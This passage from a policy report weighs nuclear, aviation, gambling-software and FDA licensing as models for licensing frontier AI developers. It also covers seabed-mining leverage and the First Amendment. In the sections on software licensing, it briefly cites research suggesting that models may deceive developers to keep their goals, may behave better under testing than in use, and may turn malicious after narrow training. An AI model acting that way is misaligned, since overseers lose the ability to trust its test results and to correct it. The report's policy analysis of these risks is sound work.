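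Chips would give the certifier more leverage than the Authority has over TMC, which can pursue an American permit without the Authority's help. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country shut out of the AI supply chain would find it hard to build a replacement. Belfield accepts that this leverage would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many sites.

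The American exit is the strongest evidence against both proposals. Many of the leading frontier developers are American, and Belfield's scheme builds on existing chip export controls, which the United States leads. The scheme might work well against a small country that wanted to host a lenient data centre, but it would be much harder to use against the United States if Washington refused to join or later left. The United States would have to join first, and even then developers might need to promise that their foreign subsidiaries would follow the same rules.

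The certifier would also need to respond quickly when a state stopped enforcing its rules. More than a year after TMC turned to the US government, the Authority was still investigating contractors. A frontier training run takes only months, and chips that a country has already imported keep working after it loses its certificate. The certifier would need the power to halt new deliveries while the dispute continued, and a way to have chips already in the country switched off.

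## Nuclear power and aviation show what makes a regulator separate

A state that sponsors a seabed miner also hopes to gain from the mine. Until 1975 the United States had a similar conflict over nuclear power, because the same agency promoted reactors and decided whether they were safe. Congress split that agency in two. A regulator that is independent of an industry's promoters can still depend heavily on the firms it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the designs of American aircraft, but it relies on the manufacturers' own employees for most of the checking.

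### Congress splits the Atomic Energy Commission

Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, developed civilian uses of nuclear materials and regulated the safety of those uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, lists these duties in its *Governing Legislation*. The duties could conflict. If safety staff doubted a reactor's cooling system, a strict ruling would delay the technology that their colleagues were trying to spread.

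During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote it and regulate it. The supporters presumably saw that people would not trust a safety approval from an agency that also promoted the technology.

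President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s. In a post about the split, the NRC (2014) credits the United States with leading the way in credible oversight, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own founding.

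The *Convention on nuclear safety*, a 1994 treaty, applies the same principle to its member countries. Each must ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Each must also give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. This second duty matters as much as the first, because an independent regulator without engineers still has to rely on what the industry tells it. The article on regulators doesn't expressly stop one head of government from giving orders to both the regulator and the promoter.

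### Who answers for a reactor

Under the same treaty, the licence holder has prime responsibility for a nuclear plant's safety, and the state must make sure the holder meets that responsibility. This is sensible because the holder runs the plant around the clock and can shut it down at once. If an inspector's approval shifted the responsibility to the regulator, the holder could excuse any accident by saying that the plant had passed its last inspection.

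A nuclear licence holder can have prime responsibility for safety without having to pay for all the harm an accident causes. American law limits what the licence holder owes to people outside the plant after a nuclear accident, and sets up a system of compensation.

The 1974 act also requires individuals to report safety problems. According to ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a summary of the statute, a director or responsible officer who learns of a violation, or of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the NRC. An officer who knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty. This duty covers a dangerous defect even if nobody has broken a rule, whereas a British senior manager answers for a breach by the firm.

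The people at a reactor's controls need personal licences from the NRC as well. The employer trains candidates and vouches for their competence, and they then take a written exam and a practical test, partly on a control-room simulator. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years, as long as the operator keeps up with training, tests and medical checks. Anyone who directs other operators needs a senior licence. The NRC can suspend or revoke either kind, so an operator who obeys a manager's order to do something forbidden could lose their livelihood.

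British regulators approve a bank's top executives, while the NRC licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. Their nearest equivalents at a frontier developer might be the staff who start training runs or decide which systems an AI agent can access. But an exam like the NRC's requires an agreed list of what can go wrong and how to respond, which exists for reactors but mostly not for frontier models.

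### A president asks for faster licences

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC* (Clark, 2026) calls it the most sweeping reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a generation. The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, and enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, it also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a role close to the one Congress separated from safety regulation in 1974.

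In June 2025 Trump also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and in January 2026 he named Ho Nieh as chairman.

The limit on fees puts subtle pressure on the NRC. The NRC charges companies for its work, but this is less of a conflict than a bank's fee for sponsoring a listing, because a reactor's owner can't go to a more lenient regulator. But suppose that after 17 months an applicant still hasn't shown that an important valve works. The NRC can refuse the licence, grant it with the doubt unresolved, or keep reviewing and perhaps not get paid for the extra work. A refusal would also meet the deadline, so the rule doesn't formally favour approval, but the choice is still uncomfortable for an agency whose chairman owes the post to a president who wants more reactors.

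The NRC has meanwhile lost many of the people who would do the reviewing. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and 59 had joined. The White House wanted to cut another 196 posts and almost a quarter of the NRC inspector general's budget.

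An internal proposal would also cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, but keep the inspectors stationed at each plant, usually two (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, pointed to the Fukushima accident in Japan, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked problems.

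In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation that put licensing and inspection staff in the same divisions. It wanted a single point of accountability, and reactor developers had complained for years that the old arrangement slowed them down. But the change creates the same difficulty as in the cable car example, because the people who might have to condemn a cable work beside the people who approved it.

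In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Department of Energy inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, so evidence from the promoter can now support an application to the regulator. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports fears that some of the data could be classified, and that the two departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards haven't changed. A promoter's funding doesn't make good data unreliable, but when senators asked Nieh in May how the NRC would check the data, he didn't answer directly.

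In a September letter, senators supported more efficient rules but worried about the combined effect of changes involving 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

The NRC is still a separate agency, but it is now less separate from the promoter than the 1974 split intended. The changes are too recent to show whether reactors have become less safe. Nieh has defended the agency's autonomy by saying that independence "does not mean isolation", and that growing demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He has a point about speed, since a regulator that never decides can drive applicants elsewhere, as the seabed Authority found. But he also told senators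 that America urgently needs energy for AI data centres. An AI regulator under the same president would face similar pressure, because the government both buys from AI firms and promotes them.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The FAA must approve the design of a new aircraft before anyone can sell it in the United States. This report calls that a product approval, but the FAA can delegate much of the work behind it to the manufacturer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA authorises the company, which then appoints employees to check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. These employees were called authorised representatives during the 737 MAX's approval, and Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they were supposed to represent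 the FAA when they did this work.

The FAA had used designees for decades, and under the earlier system each one dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the present programme, which lets an experienced manufacturer choose and manage its own representatives. Most of Boeing's representatives then dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. The engineers received far fewer routine questions, but they also heard fewer concerns.

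There is a good case for delegation. The people who designed a new wing know most about it, so aviation authorities all over the world use manufacturers' staff. Modern aircraft also have so many parts that officials would need a far larger agency to check them all. The FAA planned to leave familiar, low-risk work to companies so that its engineers could concentrate on whatever was new or dangerous. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

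The safety record was also very good. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year, and one passenger died in that whole period. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation must lead to disaster, but it doesn't prove that delegation was safe, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

### What the FAA didn't learn about the 737 MAX

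Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new aircraft from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The FAA approved the design in March 2017.

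In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The newly delegated tasks included safety documents about MCAS, which the FAA had at first kept for itself. The House committee reports that an international panel of aviation authorities thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer study and spotted the danger if they had fully understood MCAS.

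Some of what they needed to know was inside Boeing:

| When | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew had told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
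| Early 2016 | Two senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A representative doubted that pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and worried about faulty sensor readings | The representative raised this inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA |

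Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that didn't mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX all along, but it hadn't understood why it should. It did so three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

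Boeing disputes part of this account, and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide the existence of MCAS, but argues that the company played down its importance. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FAA, so the criticism of the agency doesn't rest only on a report by Democratic staff, who might be expected to be hard on a large company and a Republican administration. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

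The watchdog also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which is the most worrying part for anyone designing a licence. The representatives did not always break the rules when they failed to pass on important information, because nobody had required them to report all of it. A reactor company's officer who knew about a comparable defect would have had to report it.

### When delegation fails

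Investigators blamed the FAA's shortage of expertise first. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It had one engineer for every 62 representatives and two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work. The original plan was for the FAA to keep the risky items for itself, which required engineers who could recognise them. Boeing made this harder by describing MCAS as a small change to an old system.

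The second weakness was that the representatives depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and many had little direct contact with the FAA, the agency they were meant to represent. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. Some raised concerns with colleagues, which suggests that they took the job seriously but had nobody at the FAA to tell, or thought it wasn't their place to do so.

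Information about MCAS also got lost inside the FAA, where different groups each had only part of it. When the FAA's own specialists objected to a Boeing design, their managers sometimes overruled them. The committee gives two examples, the 737 MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft. Even a better-staffed agency might have approved software it only half understood, but hiring more engineers doesn't help if their managers side with the manufacturer.

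In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents said the agency didn't delegate certification work appropriately. Some thought senior leaders cared too much about industry's commercial goals. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew-alerting system would cost too much to install on the 737 MAX, but the evidence doesn't show that the agency was deliberately helping an American manufacturer beat a European one.

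Penalties were too small to offset these pressures. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases and faced up to $24 million more if it didn't improve. It had made over $80 billion in gross profit during roughly the period of the violations.

### Taking the work back

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve each new representative at a maker of large airliners, and supervisors who interfere with a representative's work risk a personal fine. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot. These changes directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they do less about the FAA's shortage of experts.

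A law takes time to change an agency. In February 2021 the DOT Inspector General doubted whether the FAA could reliably spot the next serious risk at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources. The chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) responded by pressing the FAA to carry out the new act without delay.

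In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it, though nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, so the new rules on certifying software wouldn't have prevented it. The FAA responded by limiting how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

The FAA has also taken back some delegated work without closing the company. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates that allow each new 737 MAX to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks. Taking back delegated work, like the planned power over British principals, is much easier than closing a company, especially when that company is the country's only maker of large airliners.

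A regulator of frontier AI would probably also have to rely on developers' staff, who know the most about their models. It could leave routine tests to them and run the new or dangerous ones itself, such as checking whether a model can carry out cyber attacks. It would need a rule against quietly handing those tests over when a release date approaches, as the FAA did with the documents on MCAS. It would also need enough people who could run the tests themselves, or it could not credibly threaten to take work back from a developer.

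## What changes when the licensed product is software

The FAA approved MCAS as one part of an aircraft, but Britain has a licence just for software. A business needs it to write online slot games for British casinos, and an approved laboratory has to test each game before release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, tried assessing software developers instead of each of their products. Both approaches could be adapted to frontier AI, but frontier models differ from slot games in several ways that make a licence harder to enforce.

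### How a slot game reaches its players

Since September 2007 it has been an offence in Britain for a business to make, supply, install or adapt gambling software without an operating licence. The Gambling Commission's guidance, *What is gambling software?*, limits the term to software for online gambling, such as programs that generate random numbers, record bets or work out winnings. Microsoft doesn't need a licence just because a casino uses its spreadsheets. Since March 2015, online casinos and bookmakers have also had to get their gambling software from licence holders, so a developer without a licence loses its British customers.

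When several firms write a game together, the Commission looks at who controls the design. A studio that sells a finished game needs a licence. If a casino hires programmers for their time and approves every design decision, only the casino needs a licence. An AI regulator would need a similar test for a developer that hires contractors to help train a model.

Senior staff at gambling companies need personal licences. The Gambling Commission's *Specified management offices* covers the chief executive, the chair and the heads of finance, compliance, marketing, money-laundering controls and gambling software. The head of compliance can't hold any of the other posts without the Commission's approval. Small operators are exempt.

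Suppose a licensed studio has written a game that should pay back an average of 95 pence for every pound staked. Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021), the studio takes the game to an approved test house. The test house checks the mathematics, reads the source code and has a computer play the game many times to see whether it pays back what it should. It also forces rare results, such as the jackpot, and has someone play the game by hand. The studio then sends the test house's report to the Commission and can release the game.

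The studio needs an official's permission to be in business, but it can release Lucky Goat without the Commission's approval once a private test house has given the product a satisfactory report. The studio chooses and pays the test house, according to the Gambling Commission's *Test Houses*, a reply to a freedom of information request in 2026. The Commission reads the reports but doesn't repeat the tests. It checks a test house's independence only when the test house applies for approval, though accreditation bodies may check it again later.

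The Gambling Commission's *Test Houses* (2023) sets fairly demanding conditions for approval: accreditation to an international standard, financial independence from gambling operators, and a report within five working days when anyone in a key post leaves. The Commission can also withdraw approval. A studio that fails at one test house may try another, but the Commission says that in practice the work stays with one firm because of cost and scheduling. The fee creates the same conflict of interest as it does for a bank that sponsors a listing. It may do less damage here, since the 14 approved test houses serve a whole industry, and losing a client would hurt them less than it would a verifier with only five AI developers as clients.

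### Which updates need another test

Developers change their games all the time, and a full test for every change would be slow and expensive. The Commission therefore requires an outside test only for changes that might affect fairness:

| Change | Who tests it |
|---|---|
| A character's hat changes colour because the rights to the old picture have expired | The developer |
| The sound stops working on a new version of a phone's software | The developer |
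| Programmers change how the game stores its symbols, to make it run faster | A test house, even though the rules of the game stay the same |
| A bonus round miscalculates a rare win | A test house |
| The developer changes the random number generator behind hundreds of games | The developer and a test house agree on a sample that includes every type and generation of game |

The developer consults its test house and decides which kind of change it is making. This tempts developers to call changes minor, so many must have a test house audit their decisions every year. A manager with a personal licence usually countersigns the result.

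Developers or their suppliers must also compare what each game actually pays with what it should pay. Luck can hide a fault until the game has been played many times. Suppose each spin of Lucky Goat costs £1 and the payout has a standard deviation of £5. After 10,000 spins, the average payout will typically be off by about 5 pence through luck (£5 divided by the square root of 10,000), so nobody could tell that the game was paying 93 pence instead of 95. After a million spins, the typical error is half a penny and the fault is obvious. The Commission also warns against combining all the results. If the phone version pays 85 pence but accounts for a tenth of the play, the overall average falls only to 94 pence.

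The testing strategy even tells companies not to answer a complaint by saying that the game passed its tests, because tests can miss errors. Regulators are seldom this frank about their own tests, and the warning applies at least as well to AI.

### A stopwatch and a missing licence

Two cases from 2026 involve problems that pre-release tests were not designed to catch. Online slots in Britain must leave at least 2.5 seconds between games, and developers check this themselves. The law firm CMS's summary, *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round*, reports that the supplier Stakelogic found one of its slots running at 1.97 seconds. It then retested its other slots and found 15 more that were too fast, some by only a thousandth of a second. Its staff had been timing the games with a manual stopwatch.

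Stakelogic had been in breach for four years. It reported the first game itself and paid £122,835, a small sum that may encourage other companies to report their own breaches. The case also shows the risk of letting developers do their own testing of features that seem simple, since the annual audit evidently didn't lead anyone to replace the stopwatch used in the tests.

The second company, Spribe, had a licence to supply software but had been running games for casinos on its own servers, which needs a different licence. The Commission suspended its software licence for five months and then gave it a warning. CMS suggests the Commission imposed no fine because the act allows fines only for breaking a licence condition, and Spribe had done something its licence didn't cover. The Commission could have prosecuted the company instead. AI licensing rules should let the regulator fine a developer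 for going beyond its licence, for example by selling access to a model when it is only licensed to train one.

### The FDA assesses developers instead of products

The FDA usually reviews medical devices one product at a time. This suits a replacement hip better than an app that changes every few weeks. According to RAPS's *MedCon*, a report from a 2022 conference, an FDA official said the existing rules "aren't optimally suited" to how companies design and improve digital health products.

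In 2017 the FDA therefore began a pilot, described in its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. The agency would assess whether a developer had a strong culture of quality and would monitor its products once patients were using them. A company that passed would face less scrutiny of each new product. Approval would depend on "how much regulators trust the manufacturer" (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*). The nine participants included Apple, Samsung, the drug company Roche and Tidepool, a small non-profit that writes software for people with diabetes.

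People involved in the pilot spoke well of it at the 2022 conference, but developers would naturally like a scheme that promised them quicker reviews. The FDA ended it that September. NAMSA's *Digital Health Software Pre-Certification Update* reports that the agency concluded the approach wasn't practical under existing law. The FDA could encourage good developers, but it couldn't replace the product reviews that Congress had required with an assessment of the company.

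Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported during the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot that at least one industry group wanted the agency to get approval from Congress first. In its final report, the FDA asked for new powers but gave no details of the system it wanted, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* complains. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's compliance work on devices, still thinks the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress (*Digital Health Precertification*).

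The pilot programme did little to show whether patients would be as safe under the new scheme, because the scheme never replaced the ordinary reviews. The 737 MAX is a reason to doubt that they would be. Boeing had a long history of building safe aircraft and would probably have done well in an assessment of its culture in 2012, the year one of its test pilots found the effects of MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, catastrophic.

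### Approving a change before anyone makes it

In December 2022, Congress made a narrower reform that let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device itself. In this "predetermined change control plan", the company says which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application each time.

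The developer of an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer might plan to retrain it every three months on new photographs, and promise to release a new version only if it still catches at least 95 per cent of the cancers in a fixed set of test pictures. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release four versions a year without asking again. It would have to make a new application for the app to diagnose eczema as well. Under the British system, the developer classifies each change when it comes up, whereas under the American plan the developer and the regulator settle much of this beforehand.

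A frontier developer could use such a plan for changes with a narrow purpose, such as blocking a newly discovered trick that gets round a model's safeguards. But a narrow change to a model's training can have broad effects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code. Some of the models also became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Changing the colour of a hat in Lucky Goat can't reduce the game's payouts, but no one can be as sure that a small amount of extra training is harmless. A plan for a frontier model would therefore have to require broad safety tests after every round of training, and a new application if the results moved beyond agreed limits.

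### Copies, borders and published weights

A program can be copied for almost nothing, and every copy works exactly like the first, whereas Boeing needs months to build another aircraft and each one gets its own certificate. One test therefore covers every copy of a program, which helps the regulator, but an approved program can also turn up in places that the licence doesn't cover.

In August 2024 the Gambling Commission found what looked like games from Evolution, a licensed supplier, on six websites whose operators had no British licence. The games were genuine, and the sites had many British visitors. According to the Commission's *Evolution Malta Holding Limited Public Statement* (2026), Evolution blocked British players as soon as the Commission told it about the games in December. In July 2026 Evolution agreed to pay £4.75 million because it hadn't done enough to find out where its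 customers were offering its games.

The remedy is to make the supplier responsible for knowing where its product goes. That can work for AI while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut a customer off. It fails if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can then run the model without the developer. The licence would have to require good protection against theft from the start, and the regulator would have to inspect that protection before any theft.

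Supervision is also weaker when the developer is abroad. Britain's gambling rules apply wherever the customer is in Britain, so a studio in Malta needs a British licence to supply a British casino. A country could apply the same rule to foreign AI developers and block those that refused to get a licence. But this would control only what they sold in that country. The country's inspectors couldn't visit a data centre in Texas or stop a training run there.

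Regulators can at least share some of the work. The *Multi-Jurisdictional Testing Framework* (2022), from IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, sets common tests for Great Britain, Denmark, Alderney and the Isle of Man, so a developer doesn't have to repeat them in each place. Common tests for AI would save time too, but stopping a foreign developer would still require its home government's cooperation, which the proposals to certify states are meant to secure.

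Publishing a model's weights does the most damage to the power to stop it. When Stakelogic understood how many of its games were too fast, it switched off everything it offered in Britain. A developer that has published its weights can't switch off the copies other people hold, even if it loses its licence. Safeguards therefore have to apply before publication, so Mark and Scher include the release of weights among the steps that would need government approval. A regulator could also require a developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, so that the developer could still withdraw it if something went wrong. This would delay useful research by outsiders and wouldn't find every danger, but the regulator would gain some experience of the model before an irreversible decision.

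### What the tests can't settle

A slot game such as Lucky Goat does one thing, and its designers can say in advance how often it should pay out. A general-purpose model might write a wedding speech or search a company's network for weaknesses, so a test house has no single figure to check, as it does when a game should return 95 pence in the pound. China's filing process narrows the problem by concentrating on what a chatbot may say. A Western regulator could choose its own short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, but its approval would cover only those dangers.

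A model's capabilities are hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many models perform better with more time to work on a problem, so a short test may understate what a customer with a larger budget could get from them. Dozens of small models working together may be more dangerous than any of them alone. Some early experiments also suggest that a model might deceive its developer to avoid having its goals changed, though researchers disagree about what these results mean outside the laboratory. A model might therefore behave better during testing than in use, unlike a game sent to a test house.

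These weaknesses undermine any approval that rests on a single set of tests. One remedy, drawn from the gambling rules, is to keep checking after release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise argue that a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring. But monitoring suits slot games because each mistake loses little money and a faulty game repeats it thousands of times. An AI system might do serious harm the first time it fails, before there is a pattern to notice.

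A licence that takes effect at release would also miss what a company does with its software before then. Developers use frontier models internally before releasing them, whereas a slot game isn't put to use until it is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer privately using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A rule about products for sale wouldn't apply to that model, because it is never offered to customers.

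Mark and Scher would require approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it to customers over the internet. After training, a developer could use the model internally for months before needing either of the other two approvals. The permission to train would need conditions covering that period, or internal use above a certain level of capability would need its own approval.

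### The case for regulating the developer

These problems are much of the reason Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger such as $1 billion of yearly research spending to one based on particular models. A law about models must define which models it covers, usually by how much computing went into their training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that total should include computing used to generate artificial training data or to restart failed training runs. They also ask how the law should treat a small model that falls below the threshold but uses a better design invented by a large, covered model. Each American state could answer differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

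If the law instead covered any model that turned out to be dangerous, companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since finding one could bring them under the law. This incentive is particularly bad when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

It is also difficult to say when a developer has made a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having each large developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, whether they are in training, stored or released. It would also have to report any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. It wouldn't matter whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new way of connecting old ones.

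Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, to answer people who would rather regulate what customers do with AI than regulate developers. The bill would have made businesses write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to things like jobs and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm could have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Customers also can't do much about a model that learnt during training to deceive people.

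A company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, but with so few frontier developers, this seems easy to spot. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. A licensing law would need to do so explicitly, because companies can use subsidiaries to work under different rules, as The Metals Company has done by pursuing seabed mining under two legal systems.

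A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but reply that the leading developers would still create special risks of their own. They add that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour heavy spending on defending important infrastructure instead.

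I think their argument is still a reason to start with the largest developers, but this makes the rule on publishing weights more urgent. A group that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards has spent far less than $1 billion. Licensing the developer can help only if the regulator can stop the developer from publishing the weights. The law could also cover any company that has trained a model above a certain cost, whatever its annual budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this mixed approach is worth considering.

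The FDA's pilot would have trusted the developers it regulated, but regulating a developer doesn't require that trust. British slot developers have a company licence and still need an outside test of every new game. A regulator could similarly require a frontier developer to have a licence covering its security, staff and internal use of models, and to get separate approval for its riskiest releases.

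### Whether software counts as speech

In the United States, a developer might argue that licensing AI violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before it occurs. Whether an AI licence counts as one depends first on whether software is speech.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Federal rules on arms exports covered encryption software, so he needed a licence. He argued that the rules stopped him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one in 1999. That decision never became binding, because the court withdrew it to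 rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Mark and Scher read the 1999 decision narrowly, as protecting Snuffle because researchers used it to communicate with one another, rather than because all software is speech. Other appeals courts reasoned similarly. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit said that code can be both functional and expressive, but still upheld the restriction at issue.

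Mark and Scher apply this to the parts of an AI system. People write training algorithms, read them and discuss them, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Nobody reads trillions of weights to learn another person's ideas, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine, so they probably don't get the same protection. The text a model produces is probably protected, at least when a person uses the model to express something. A critic could answer that this division is artificial, because language models exist to produce language, and stopping the release of a model's weights also stops everything people might have written with it.

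### Whether a licence could survive in court

Mark and Scher think a licence could survive with the right safeguards even if a court decided that a model was speech. The regulator would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly. Developers would need to be able to go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard fits awkwardly with the licence. Mark and Scher want a developer to show that its model is safe before the regulator lets it proceed. If the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for the reasons above, the regulator can refuse because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. But if the developer sues and the government has to justify the refusal, the government may lose because it can't show that the model is dangerous. The law would need to let the regulator refuse because a specific piece of evidence was missing,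 and a court would have to accept that as a sufficient reason.

The court would also ask whether the licence depends on the content of the model's output. A rule that depends on the content of speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few rules meet that standard. A content-neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon examines the content of its answers, so it might have to meet the stricter standard. Mark and Scher believe it could meet that standard, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proof that those groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States.

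The comparison is plausible for biological weapons, but much less so for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, which Mark and Scher concede may be too abstract for some judges. Critics would add that training a model to pass a safety test can also change the political opinions in its answers, so the government would indirectly be shaping those answers. A licence governing the company's conduct seems easier to defend. For instance, a duty to guard the weights against theft applies regardless of what the model outputs.

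The later cases are somewhat encouraging for regulators. Courts have allowed a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors and upheld restrictions on computer files that help people make untraceable guns. The judges didn't agree on whether the software was speech, but they accepted that the government could regulate what it did. However, none of these cases involved software that could hold a conversation, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

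Mark and Scher say a licence would probably also need a new act of Congress, because courts expect Congress to decide such large questions. The FDA's pilot is a good reason to take that seriously. Mark and Scher also worry that the usual rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI, but an agency that skipped them would give developers another reason to sue.

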